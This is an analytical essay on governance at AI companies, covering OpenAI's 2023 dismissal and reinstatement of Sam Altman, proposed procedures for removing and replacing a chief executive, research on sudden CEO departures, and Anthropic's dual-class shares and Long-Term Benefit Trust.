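*How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (Axios, 2023) gives Brockman's account of how the board notified people. On Thursday night Sutskever texted Altman to ask for a talk at noon on Friday. When Altman joined the video call, every director except Brockman was there. Sutskever told him the board was firing him and the news would go out very soon. At 12.19 Sutskever texted Brockman, and on a call a few minutes later Brockman learned that he had lost his board seat but would keep his job. OpenAI published the news at about the same time. Murati was the only senior manager who had known since the night before. According to an analysis by the law firm Foley & Lardner, Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into the company, heard minutes before the public.

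In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) attributed the decision to a "deliberative review process" in which the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board gave no example. It predicted a "seamless transition" under Murati.

Brockman resigned that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the director of research. By the next morning, Altman's allies were at his house designing a replacement company called Phoenix, Brockman later told Farnam Street. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

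The board struggled to explain the dismissal. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) quotes a weekend message in which the company told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with its financial, business, safety or security practices. The company instead blamed a "breakdown in communications". On Sunday the directors returned to a more serious charge, that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not signing a statement, apparently the one the directors made that Sunday.

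At a meeting that weekend, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed the exchange in his deposition and said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that these weren't among them. Her answer was defensible as an argument about a charity whose duty is to humanity, but several hundred people whose jobs and shares were at stake took it as a reason to leave and quoted it in their letter to the board.

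The directors also considered a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever remembered a call on Saturday or Sunday with Anthropic's leaders, who would have run the combined company. He was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that Toner supported it most strongly. Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The board was improvising, since it began looking for a lasting replacement the day after the dismissal.

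The board had put Murati in charge on Friday, but by Sunday she was working to reverse its decision. She moved to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported, and late on Sunday or early on Monday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. In the 78 texts between Murati and Altman that Field describes, she told him that things were going "directionally very bad" and hoped that Nadella could help to undo Shear's appointment.

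Nadella had offered to hire Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. He testified that what began as people leaving had turned into talk of a new company, and that he wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Altman and Nadella were discussing these sums, which suggests that the offer was serious.

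By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft. iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg, counts more than 700 signatures among about 770 employees, while Field counts more than 750. Murati signed first. The signatories attacked the process behind the dismissal and objected that the board had replaced Murati within two days. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal derailed a deal in which investors were about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

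Sutskever also signed. According to CTech, he later testified that he had feared the company would collapse if he didn't. After he changed sides, the board no longer had the majority that had decided to remove Altman. Under the settlement OpenAI announced, Altman returned as chief executive under a board of Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The directors did win something, since neither Altman nor Brockman got a board seat back at first.

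### Where the accounts conflict

The most important conflict is over whether safety had anything to do with it. McCauley agreed in her deposition that six incidents had contributed to the decision, and four of them concerned safety oversight:

- Altman had been slow to accept an AI safety expert as a director.
- He had told the board that its joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4.
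- He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without that board's review.
- He had claimed that the legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo needed no review.

The other two were his failure to tell the directors before ChatGPT's release and a false report that McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

Yet the company told its staff that weekend that safety practices were not the reason, and a later review agreed. Both accounts can be true if the directors were worried more about whether Altman told them the truth about safety reviews than about any particular model. But few employees could have worked that out from the phrase "not consistently candid".

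Murati's role is harder to settle. She testified that Altman sowed chaos and sometimes deceived her, but that she wanted him to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She also said the board had not followed a trustworthy process. Toner remembered her as "remarkably passive" and unwilling to tell her team that she had helped to persuade the directors. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati texted Altman that the directors had walked her through all their reasons, so she had heard the case against him by Sunday night. She may have found it weak, or it may have come too late to matter.

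Altman denies the central charge. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and described some of the disputes as misunderstandings, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Toner said there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). A pattern can be a good reason to dismiss someone, but it is difficult to prove without interviewing witnesses and difficult to explain in a short statement.

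### What the WilmerHale review found

In December 2023 a committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents, conducted dozens of interviews and reported in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary.

According to the summary, the directors acted within their "broad discretion" when they dismissed Altman, but they did so on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The summary also reports that they believed the dismissal would ease internal management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company. WilmerHale attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

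The lawyers also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means only that the board wasn't obliged to dismiss him. It could still have had good reasons to do so. The summary doesn't include WilmerHale's view, if it had one, on whether Altman had deceived anyone.

OpenAI never published the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024). Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, 2026). McCauley had doubted Taylor's independence because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director, but Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt it. The findings about haste are probably reliable, because Sutskever and Toner, who had voted for the dismissal, later described much the same process.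 The findings about motive deserve more caution, because the public has only a summary issued by the company whose chief executive was under investigation.

### What a written procedure could have changed

Suppose OpenAI's board had adopted a removal procedure in the summer of 2023, before Sutskever wrote his memo. The procedure requires an outside lawyer to check any serious complaint about the chief executive. Before announcing a removal, the board must also have a committed successor, a statement, and a plan for staff and investors.

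In October the lawyer would have interviewed the people named in the memo. The interviews would have discredited some allegations and strengthened others, leaving the directors with perhaps three incidents they could prove instead of a long list they mostly believed. This would have been the largest improvement, because every later step depended on the board having reasons it could state and defend. It would also have been the hardest to keep secret, since some of the witnesses were close to Altman.

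Under the procedure, the directors would have asked Murati on Thursday 16 November to confirm in writing that she would serve as chief executive, that she had read the reasons for the decision and that she would explain it to the staff. According to Toner, Murati didn't want the post unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. If she had refused to sign, the directors would have learned that they could not rely on her while they could still postpone the vote, rather than over the weekend. The procedure might also have disqualified her, because she was the main source of the evidence. Employees who discovered that the new chief executive had supplied the screenshots could reasonably have suspected a plot.

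On Friday the board publishes a statement approved by every director and the successor, and nobody gives a different explanation on Saturday. A director speaks to the staff within the hour. Another calls Nadella, and a third calls the investors who are about to buy employees' shares. The board can't make those investors go ahead, but it can announce that it wants the sale to continue and that no employee will lose shares because of the change.

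No procedure for the board's own conduct could have stopped Altman's friends from gathering at his house on Saturday, or Nadella from offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI. California generally refuses to enforce agreements not to compete, so the employees would still have been free to accept. Microsoft also held broad rights to OpenAI's technology under the companies' 2023 agreement, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, so people who moved might still have been able to continue much of their work.

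When OpenAI negotiated Microsoft's investment, it could have asked Microsoft to promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff for six months after a change of leadership. That might have weakened the staff's threat to leave for Microsoft. Microsoft might have refused, and promises not to hire can conflict with competition law. But the negotiations were the best time to ask, because OpenAI had something Microsoft wanted.

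### Lack of preparation or lack of power

Many governance specialists thought that the board had the authority to dismiss Altman but used it badly. Those MacLellan interviewed during the crisis criticised the exclusion of the chair, the Friday announcement and the failure to consult investors. One of them, Jo-Ellen Pozner of Santa Clara University, thought that the board might have made the right decision but undermined it by carrying it out poorly. Sutskever similarly testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced in board matters, and that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

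The other reading is that preparation would have made little difference. Most of the staff were loyal to Altman, many of them associated a pending share sale with him, and a partner company could afford to employ them all. Foley & Lardner's lawyers fault the board's planning, but they warn clients not to confuse legal control with actual power. On this view, the directors had legal control of a company that could have lost its staff by Christmas.

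An invented example shows how both readings could be partly right. Suppose that 100 of the 770 employees would follow Altman whatever happened, 170 would stay whatever happened, and the other 500 would leave only if they expected at least half of their colleagues to go. With these preferences fixed, the outcome depends on what employees expect. If they expect only the loyal 100 to leave, the 500 stay and the company survives. If they expect a mass departure, 600 people leave.

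In such a company, the first two days matter a great deal. A silent board, an interim chief executive who wants her predecessor back and a public letter that gains names by the hour all lead people to expect a mass departure. A prepared board could have countered that expectation, but Microsoft's offer also made leaving safer, so some of the 500 would have been willing to go even if only a third of their colleagues did.

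It is also uncertain how many of the people who signed the letter would have left. Signing is much easier than resigning, and if the letter helped bring the old chief executive back, they wouldn't have to resign at all. The directors could have tested the threat only by risking the company, and Sutskever, who had more at stake financially than almost anyone, wasn't willing to do that.

Good preparation would probably have slowed the collapse and won the directors better terms, but it would have been much less likely to keep Altman out. The procedure might have helped most before the vote, when a refusal from Murati or a cautious conversation with a major investor would have shown the directors how little support they had. They could then have demanded something smaller that they could enforce, such as new independent directors or a formal duty to report safety reviews to the board.

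The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino that the directors had "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", because Altman stayed while the directors and leading researchers most concerned about safety left. He and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI's directors to the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, who in 2021 tried to stop the company's Israeli licensee from selling its ice cream. The parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the licensee permanent rights. Fried is judging by results, which can be unfair to a decision made under uncertainty. But before it votes, a board should consider what will happen if it loses, and there is no sign that OpenAI's board did.

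### What a removal procedure could contain

A board usually doesn't need a reason to dismiss its chief executive, and it shouldn't give up that freedom. If a procedure allowed dismissal only on listed grounds, the chief executive could contest each one in court while still running the company. The procedure should instead list grounds on which the board must open an inquiry, such as misleading the directors about something they have to decide, hiding a financial interest, or evading a required safety review.

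Each ground for removal should describe an event that somebody can check. Toner testified that the directors found out that Altman owned OpenAI's startup investment fund while serving as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Under a written rule, that discovery alone could have started an inquiry into a narrow question that documents could answer. Without such a rule, the directors let their doubts build up into a "pattern" without investigating them.

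For the invented company with seven directors, a procedure might look like this:

| Stage | Who decides | Longest duration | What the stage requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private inquiry | Any three directors | Two weeks | A written complaint on a listed ground, and an outside lawyer |
| Paid leave | Four directors | Four weeks | A committed stand-in, an approved statement and plans for staff and investors |
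| Reply | The chief executive | First two weeks of the leave | The allegations and main evidence in writing |
| Final vote | Four directors | Last day of the leave | The lawyer's report and the chief executive's reply |

If four directors haven't voted for removal by the last day, the chief executive returns. This default favours the person in office, which is a disadvantage when the complaint is serious. Making removal the default would be worse, because the chief executive could then lose the job without a majority vote.

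In the invented company, where the other directors are split three to three over the chief executive, the three critics could open an inquiry on their own. They could impose leave only after the evidence had persuaded a fourth director. That seems right for a board evenly split over facts nobody has yet examined.

The investigator needs to be independent of both sides. At OpenAI, Sutskever was the accuser, compiled the evidence and cast a necessary vote. A stricter rule would let the accuser give evidence but not vote. On a small board, that could leave too few directors for a quorum. If Sutskever and Altman had both stood aside, the three independent directors would have needed Brockman to reach four, the usual quorum for a board of six, and he could have blocked the decision by staying away. The procedure therefore has to specify in advance whether a director who stands aside still counts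 towards the quorum.

WilmerHale's review took about three months, which is too long to leave a fast-growing company under an interim chief executive. A lawyer who examines three allegations instead of a whole working relationship could plausibly finish in six weeks if the company has agreed beforehand to hand over messages and make witnesses available.

An executive on paid leave, unlike one who has been dismissed, still works for the company and owes it loyalty, so organising a rival firm could be a breach of duty. Altman owed OpenAI much less once it had fired him, and a rival, Phoenix, was taking shape by the next morning. Leave is also easier to reverse. If an inquiry finds that the allegations are false, the chief executive can return without a revolt to force the decision. But many people will treat leave as a slow dismissal, and the company still needs someone to run it, with clear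 limits on what that person may do.

The board should prepare separate statements for the chief executive's leave, removal and return. Publishing detailed accusations before anyone has proved them risks a defamation lawsuit, while a statement as bare as OpenAI's encourages speculation. When a leave begins, the board can safely name the general subject of the inquiry, who is conducting it, when it will end and who is in charge until then. Employees are more likely to wait four weeks for an answer if they know that one is coming.

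### Notice and the risk of a counter-campaign

The obvious objection to giving notice is that the chief executive will use the time to gather support. OpenAI's directors had grounds for this fear. Toner testified that Altman and Brockman had proposed removing D'Angelo from the board in April 2023, and that she thought they were looking for an excuse because he had become more active in oversight. In October, Altman and Sutskever discussed whether Toner should leave, and Sutskever at one point expressed support for it. The majority for removing Altman was four to two, so losing any one of the four would have ended the attempt, and Altman might well have brought that about within a week.

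But surprise protected only the vote. Altman's supporters began organising within hours. The board had told almost nobody what it was doing, and that secrecy had kept both Altman and the directors from preparing, so after one undisturbed day the directors had to improvise for the next four.

The order of steps can remove much of the conflict. In the procedure above, the chief executive learns of the private inquiry only if it leads to leave. Notice comes when the leave begins, which is also when the chief executive loses control of staff, systems and announcements. The chief executive can then reply before the final decision. This is less fair than giving notice before taking any action, but much fairer than dismissing the chief executive on a video call without warning or a chance to reply.

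The board also has to protect its members, since a threatened chief executive may try to replace a director instead of answering the complaint. OpenAI's nonprofit board chose its own members in 2023, so it could have adopted a rule against adding or removing directors during an inquiry. At most companies, stockholders can remove directors regardless of board policy.

Leaks are the remaining weakness. If each person who knows about the inquiry has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is about 14 per cent with three people and 40 per cent with ten. The directors should therefore bring in a lawyer first and the stand-in next, and tell the largest investor only shortly before the announcement. They also need a version of the statement that they can publish within an hour if the news gets out early. A leak may do less harm than it seems, because employees who hear that an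 outside lawyer is examining three specific complaints have less to be angry about than employees who hear that their chief executive has suddenly gone without explanation.

### What OpenAI has changed since

When it announced the review's findings, OpenAI adopted new corporate governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created more board committees. Three directors with experience of running or advising large organisations joined the board, and Altman regained his seat. These appointments address the complaint that the old board was small and inexperienced. Such a hotline could have let Murati report her concerns without passing screenshots to a colleague. But the announcement did not describe a procedure for investigating or removing a chief executive.

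The restructuring of October 2025 added little independent oversight of Altman, because the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors, has mostly the same people on its board. Critics doubt that these directors would dismiss him even with good reason. Gioino reports that Altman himself selected the current board. That is at least an overstatement for the board that took over in November 2023, since it included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Taylor testified that Altman has "been forthright with me and the other board members", according to The Slop's *The year-long case against Altman*. If so, the directors have had no reason to act, and outsiders cannot judge their independence from their inaction.

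The directors' incentives are a stronger reason for doubt. Anyone who joins OpenAI's board knows that three of the four people who dismissed Altman lost their seats within a week and had to explain themselves under oath for years. The employees and Microsoft still have the kind of power they used to defeat the old board. A director today might have better evidence and advice than Toner had and still conclude that a vote to remove the chief executive isn't worth holding.

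Fried worries about the opposite danger, that a board will dismiss a chief executive recklessly. He argues that OpenAI's directors are legally no more constrained than they were in 2023, and that although the present ones are "probably not going to do anything crazy", their successors might. He prefers Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of investors can abolish the trust that elects most of the board and remove the directors it chose. Fried expects directors who face that threat to back off when investors object strongly. This protects investors from a reckless dismissal, but it would also make it harder for the board to remove a popular chief executive when it has good reason to.

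## Succession: who takes over, and for how long

A company can lose its chief executive suddenly through death, illness, resignation or dismissal. Someone then has to take over immediately, with the authority to sign contracts and order a halt. The board also has to choose a lasting successor, which can take months. If the person who left held a large block of votes, those votes have to pass to someone, and control of the company passes with them. A rule for one of these matters may not settle the other two.

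Jensen Huang resigned with immediate effect on 12 November 2026 as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large AI models (Revell, 2026, *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO*). Nvidia announced the same day that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would serve as interim chief executive until the board named a permanent one, and that the board would consider internal and external candidates. It also appointed its first chair. Nvidia's shares carry one vote each and Huang owned a small fraction of them, so his departure did not put control of the company in doubt. But the announcement set no end date for Kress's term, and she also remained finance chief. The company was due to report its quarterly results five days later.

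Choosing a successor is the easy part of a succession plan. OpenAI's board also had one ready in November 2023. Mira Murati had accepted the post the evening before the dismissal, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), but the board replaced her within three days.

### Emergency plans and emergency bylaws

An emergency succession plan names an acting chief executive and at least one alternate in case the chief executive is missing, and describes the event that puts one of them in charge. It should also limit what the acting chief executive may do. At an AI developer, for example, they might need the board's consent to release a new model, end a halt or dismiss the head of safety, because those decisions are hard to reverse.

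A succession plan should take particular care with the chief executive's safety duties. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive shares the final judgement on risk assessments with the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the officer became acting chief executive, they would make that judgement alone, so the plan should name a different person for one of the two roles.

The plan also needs an end date for the acting appointment. The invented company might give its acting chief executive 90 days. If the board has not chosen a successor by then, the acting chief executive should stay, because leaving the post empty would be worse. But the chair should have to explain the delay to staff and stockholders.

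Companies have reasons to keep the chosen successor's name secret. A rival may try to hire that person, and a deputy everyone knows is next in line can become a second centre of power. But a company can still publish that it has chosen a successor, when the board last confirmed the choice, and how long that person could serve.

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to publish governance guidelines that cover how they choose a chief executive and how they would replace one who retires or is lost in an emergency. Companies don't have to disclose the successor's name, and two vague sentences could satisfy the rule. Nasdaq, where Anthropic, Nvidia, Alphabet and Meta all trade, has no equivalent rule.

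Delaware law offers a stronger tool for a narrower set of events. Section 110 of its corporation statute lets a board adopt emergency bylaws that override the ordinary bylaws and the charter during an attack on the United States, a nuclear disaster or another catastrophe. The legislature added epidemics in 2020. Under emergency bylaws, any officer or director can call a board meeting, and whoever attends can count as a quorum. The board can also approve in advance a list of people who will serve as directors if too few regular directors can attend, and set a line of succession for officers. Anyone who follows the emergency bylaws is liable only for wilful misconduct.

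A fight over the chief executive is not a catastrophe under section 110, so the section would not have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. An AI system that disabled communications across a region might qualify as a "similar emergency condition". That uncertainty is dangerous during a dispute, because three of a board's seven directors could declare a catastrophe and call themselves a quorum in order to meet without the other four. A board that adopts emergency bylaws can reduce the risk by having them take effect only after an event it doesn't control, such as a government's declaration of an emergency.

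### When the chief executive claims to be fit

When a chief executive dies, the office is clearly vacant, but a chief executive who has been ill may insist on returning when colleagues think the illness has impaired the executive's judgement. The best-known rule for this problem is section 4 of the 25th Amendment to the US Constitution, which the states ratified in 1967, after President Kennedy's assassination.

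The vice president and a majority of the heads of the executive departments can declare in writing to the leaders of Congress that the president is unable to do the job. (Congress may set up another body to take the department heads' place.) The vice president then becomes acting president at once. If the president declares in writing that no inability exists, the president returns to power unless the vice president and the same majority repeat their declaration within four days. If they do, Congress must decide. It must assemble within 48 hours if it is not in session, and then has 21 days to act. The president returns unless two-thirds of each house find the president unable within that time.

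The text isn't explicit about who holds power during the four days. The usual reading is that the vice president does, since otherwise control could pass back and forth twice in a week. A company that borrows the rule should state in writing who has control during this period.

The amendment deliberately sets a higher threshold than impeachment, which requires only a simple majority in the House to bring charges and two-thirds of the Senate to convict. Power is therefore easy to transfer for a few days but hard to transfer for longer.

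Suppose the chief executive of the invented company has a seizure on the Friday flight and wakes in a foreign hospital, confused about the date. An adapted rule might work like this:

| | 25th Amendment, section 4 | Invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares the incapacity | Vice president and a majority of department heads | Named deputy and three of five senior executives |
| Who acts meanwhile | Vice president | Named deputy |
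| Time to answer the leader's claim to be fit | Four days | One day |
| Who decides | Both houses of Congress | The other six directors |
| Deadline | 21 days | Seven days |
| Votes needed | Two-thirds of each house | Four |
| Default | The president returns | The chief executive returns |

On Saturday the deputy and three executives sign the declaration, and the deputy handles the safety alarm. On Monday the chief executive emails the board, claiming a full recovery. The four signatories repeat their declaration on Tuesday, and the directors have until the following Tuesday to read a doctor's report and vote. If they split three to three, the chief executive returns.

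The comparison first fails at the two-thirds vote. On a board of six, two-thirds is four votes, which is also an ordinary majority. Requiring five would add nothing, because four directors could dismiss a chief executive they thought unfit. The amendment protects someone voters elected, whereas a chief executive normally serves for as long as the board wishes. The parts of the amendment that are useful to a company are the immediate transfer, the deadline and the default.

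A company deputy is also in a weaker position than a vice president, whom the president cannot dismiss. The chief executive could dismiss the deputy from a hospital bed, along with any executive who seemed likely to sign the declaration. A president can dismiss department heads in the same way, which is a known weakness of the amendment. The company's rule should therefore suspend the chief executive's power to dismiss the deputy and other executives as soon as anyone tells the board that a declaration is coming.

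The Twenty-fifth Amendment covers inability, and a board that borrows its procedure shouldn't stretch it to cover dishonesty. Directors who suspected a chief executive of misleading them could avoid an awkward inquiry by calling the problem medical, but employees would probably see through it, and American disability discrimination law would give the chief executive a claim. Nobody has ever used section 4 of the amendment against a president, so its deadlines are also untested in a real dispute.

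### What happens to companies that lose a chief executive suddenly

Researchers prefer to study the sudden deaths of chief executives because these come close to natural experiments. A fatal accident can happen at any company, whereas a chief executive who resigns or is dismissed often leaves one that was already in trouble, so its later results may have little to do with the departure.

*Deaths of CEOs* (Behn, Dawley and colleagues, 2006) found that companies whose chief executives had died performed worse afterwards the longer they took to name a successor. This supports having a candidate ready, but some of the poor performance would have followed anyway. The death is random, but the board chooses how long to wait, and a company with poor prospects or a thin management team will take longer to find someone willing and able to lead it. *Worth the wait?* (Rivolta, 2018) looked at delays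 after unplanned departures of all kinds. This gave it more cases, but the departures were no longer random, because some of those executives left for reasons connected with how the company was doing.

Waiting for a better chief executive can be sensible even if the company suffers in the meantime. Suppose a company loses 2 units of value each month it lacks a permanent chief executive, and a four-month search finds someone who adds 0.2 units a month more than the candidate at hand. The company loses 8 units during the search and comes out ahead if the new chief executive stays longer than 40 months. It can reduce this loss by naming a capable acting chief executive on the first day, so it helps to plan the two appointments separately.

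However, Ballinger and Marcel found in *The Use of an Interim CEO during Succession Episodes and Firm Performance* (2010) that companies that used an interim chief executive tended to perform worse and were more likely to fail, especially when the interim was not the board's chair. The chair already knows the directors and has some authority over other executives. But in a leadership dispute, the chair may be a party to the quarrel, as Greg Brockman would have been at OpenAI.

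Most findings on inside and outside successors come from leadership turnover in general rather than from crises. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2004) found that performance improved more when the successor came from outside. But boards often hire outsiders after a period of poor performance, and such periods tend to end, so an outsider may get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. At an AI developer, an outsider would need months to learn what the safety staff already know about the company's models. That is a reason to choose an insider to take over immediately on an interim basis, but it matters much less when choosing a permanent successor.

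More recent work avoids some of these problems by studying absences. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) used hospital records to study Danish companies whose chief executive fell ill. Profitability and investment suffered, and the effect was greater at growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff. There was no similar effect when other senior executives were in hospital. They conclude that contingency plans for a chief executive's absence are valuable. AI developers are growing quickly and depend heavily on skilled staff, so the finding probably applies to them, although most of the Danish companies were small.

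Investors also seem to think that chief executives matter more than they used to. *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (Quigley, Crossland and Campbell, 2017) examined 240 sudden deaths of chief executives at American public companies between 1950 and 2009 and found that share prices moved further, up or down, in later decades. Johnson, Magee and colleagues (1985) found that share prices tended to rise when the executive who died was a founder, perhaps because investors thought some founders had stayed too long and were too powerful to remove.

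All of this research measures profits, investment or share prices, and a developer could do well on all three while its safety work deteriorated. A death is also a much simpler event than a contested dismissal, because nobody is organising to bring the old chief executive back.

### Who controls Anthropic

Succession to control matters most at companies where a few people hold special votes. Anthropic described such an arrangement in its filing of 26 October 2026, before its shares began trading in November. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes five classes of stock, two of which have only one share each.

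| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all the shares |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters |
| E | Employees | Votes on specified protections |

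The founders' share has no claim on profits, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, so their combined voting power is somewhat more than 50.1 per cent.

According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust elects four of the seven directors, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. The general vote elects the other three, so winning it would not give the founders control of the board. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, adds that the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They have influence mainly through choosing directors, who choose the chief executive.

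The four directors elected by the trust could dismiss Dario Amodei even if the other three opposed it. The founders could not vote those four out, because the general vote doesn't cover their seats. Their remedy would be to override the trust itself.

Anthropic designed the trust in 2023 with that possibility in mind. Its outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the size required grows over time. In October 2026, loops found no such override in the charter then in force and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the new arrangement as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them.

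If that reading is right, the employees would decide a dispute between the founders and the trust. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and prevailed by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a vote. Outside investors, by contrast, have lost power. Jesse Fried liked Anthropic's structure because investors could abolish the trust, but if the override uses the general vote, holders of 49.9 per cent cannot reach any majority without the founders.

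A vacancy can also leave the trust without the majority it has the right to elect. When loops described the board in October, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The charter at the time gave Amodei a tie-breaking vote except where he had a conflict of interest, so he could not have used it to save his own job.

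The trust has its own succession problem. It has five positions, and one was vacant when Anthropic completed its prospectus. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and appoint their successors by majority vote, so four trustees can split two against two and appoint nobody. They must also notify the board's nominating committee of an appointment and, under the 2023 design, consult the directors and the chief executive. That is reasonable in ordinary times, but during a dispute over the chief executive it would give one side early warning of an appointment and a chance to object. A short rule suspending these duties while the board is investigating the chief executive would prevent this.

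### What happens as the founders leave

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, share the founders' vote with five others: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the seven can name successors confidentially and in ranked order. A ranked list is good practice in any emergency plan, but stockholders cannot see the names on this one, which could affect who controls a company worth about $1.5 trillion.

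While all seven founders remain, four have to agree on how to cast the 50.1 per cent, but if only three remain, two are enough. Control therefore becomes more concentrated as founders leave. The share lapses once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days.

The arrangement has a sensible default for deadlocks. If no majority of the founders agrees, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, so it does not change the outcome. This also gives a dissenting founder some leverage. If three of the seven favour a proposal and three oppose it, the seventh can leave the decision to the other stockholders by not taking a side.

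Once the founders' share has gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Stockholders will then be able to replace only some of their directors in any one year. Even an investor who bought most of the Class A shares and waited three years would win at most three of the seven seats, because the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic after enough founders have left. The filing also covers the possibility that the trust's share passes to somebody who doesn't support the company's mission. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

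These rules cover in unusual detail who will elect directors in twenty years, but they don't determine who would run the company immediately after Dario Amodei left.

### The company's reasons and the critics' case

Anthropic argued in 2023 that AI could do great harm or good to people who have no contract with the company and so no way to bargain with it. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, which pushes directors to favour them. Becoming a public benefit corporation lets directors consider other people's interests but doesn't make them accountable to those people. Anthropic meant trustees with no financial stake to provide that accountability, mainly in extreme events. For example, the trustees could ensure that the company's leaders had reason to test models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market.

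The argument for the founders' share is different. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, another Reuters report, quotes the filing's description of the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* said the purpose was to insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price.

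The two arguments are hard to reconcile. The trust exists because people with money at stake may judge safety poorly, and each founder's Class A shares were worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. The founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their equity weakens this objection, but the remaining fifth, about $4 billion each, is still a large stake.

Insulation from stockholders can also help or harm safety, because stockholders are sometimes the ones asking for caution. Reuters gives the example of Meta, which for years resisted stockholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

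Mowshowitz criticises the trustees' expertise because he thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its membership supports his view. The five original trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research organisation. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, remains from that group. The other three current trustees are a former head of the US Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a Harvard physicist. The trustees may be well suited to judging whether a chief executive is honest, but they would need outside help to judge whether a model is safe.

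loops wants Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, neither of which was public in early October. That request is hard to argue with. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when commercial and safety interests collide, and the answer depends on the exact majority needed to overrule the trustees.

### What other developers have made public

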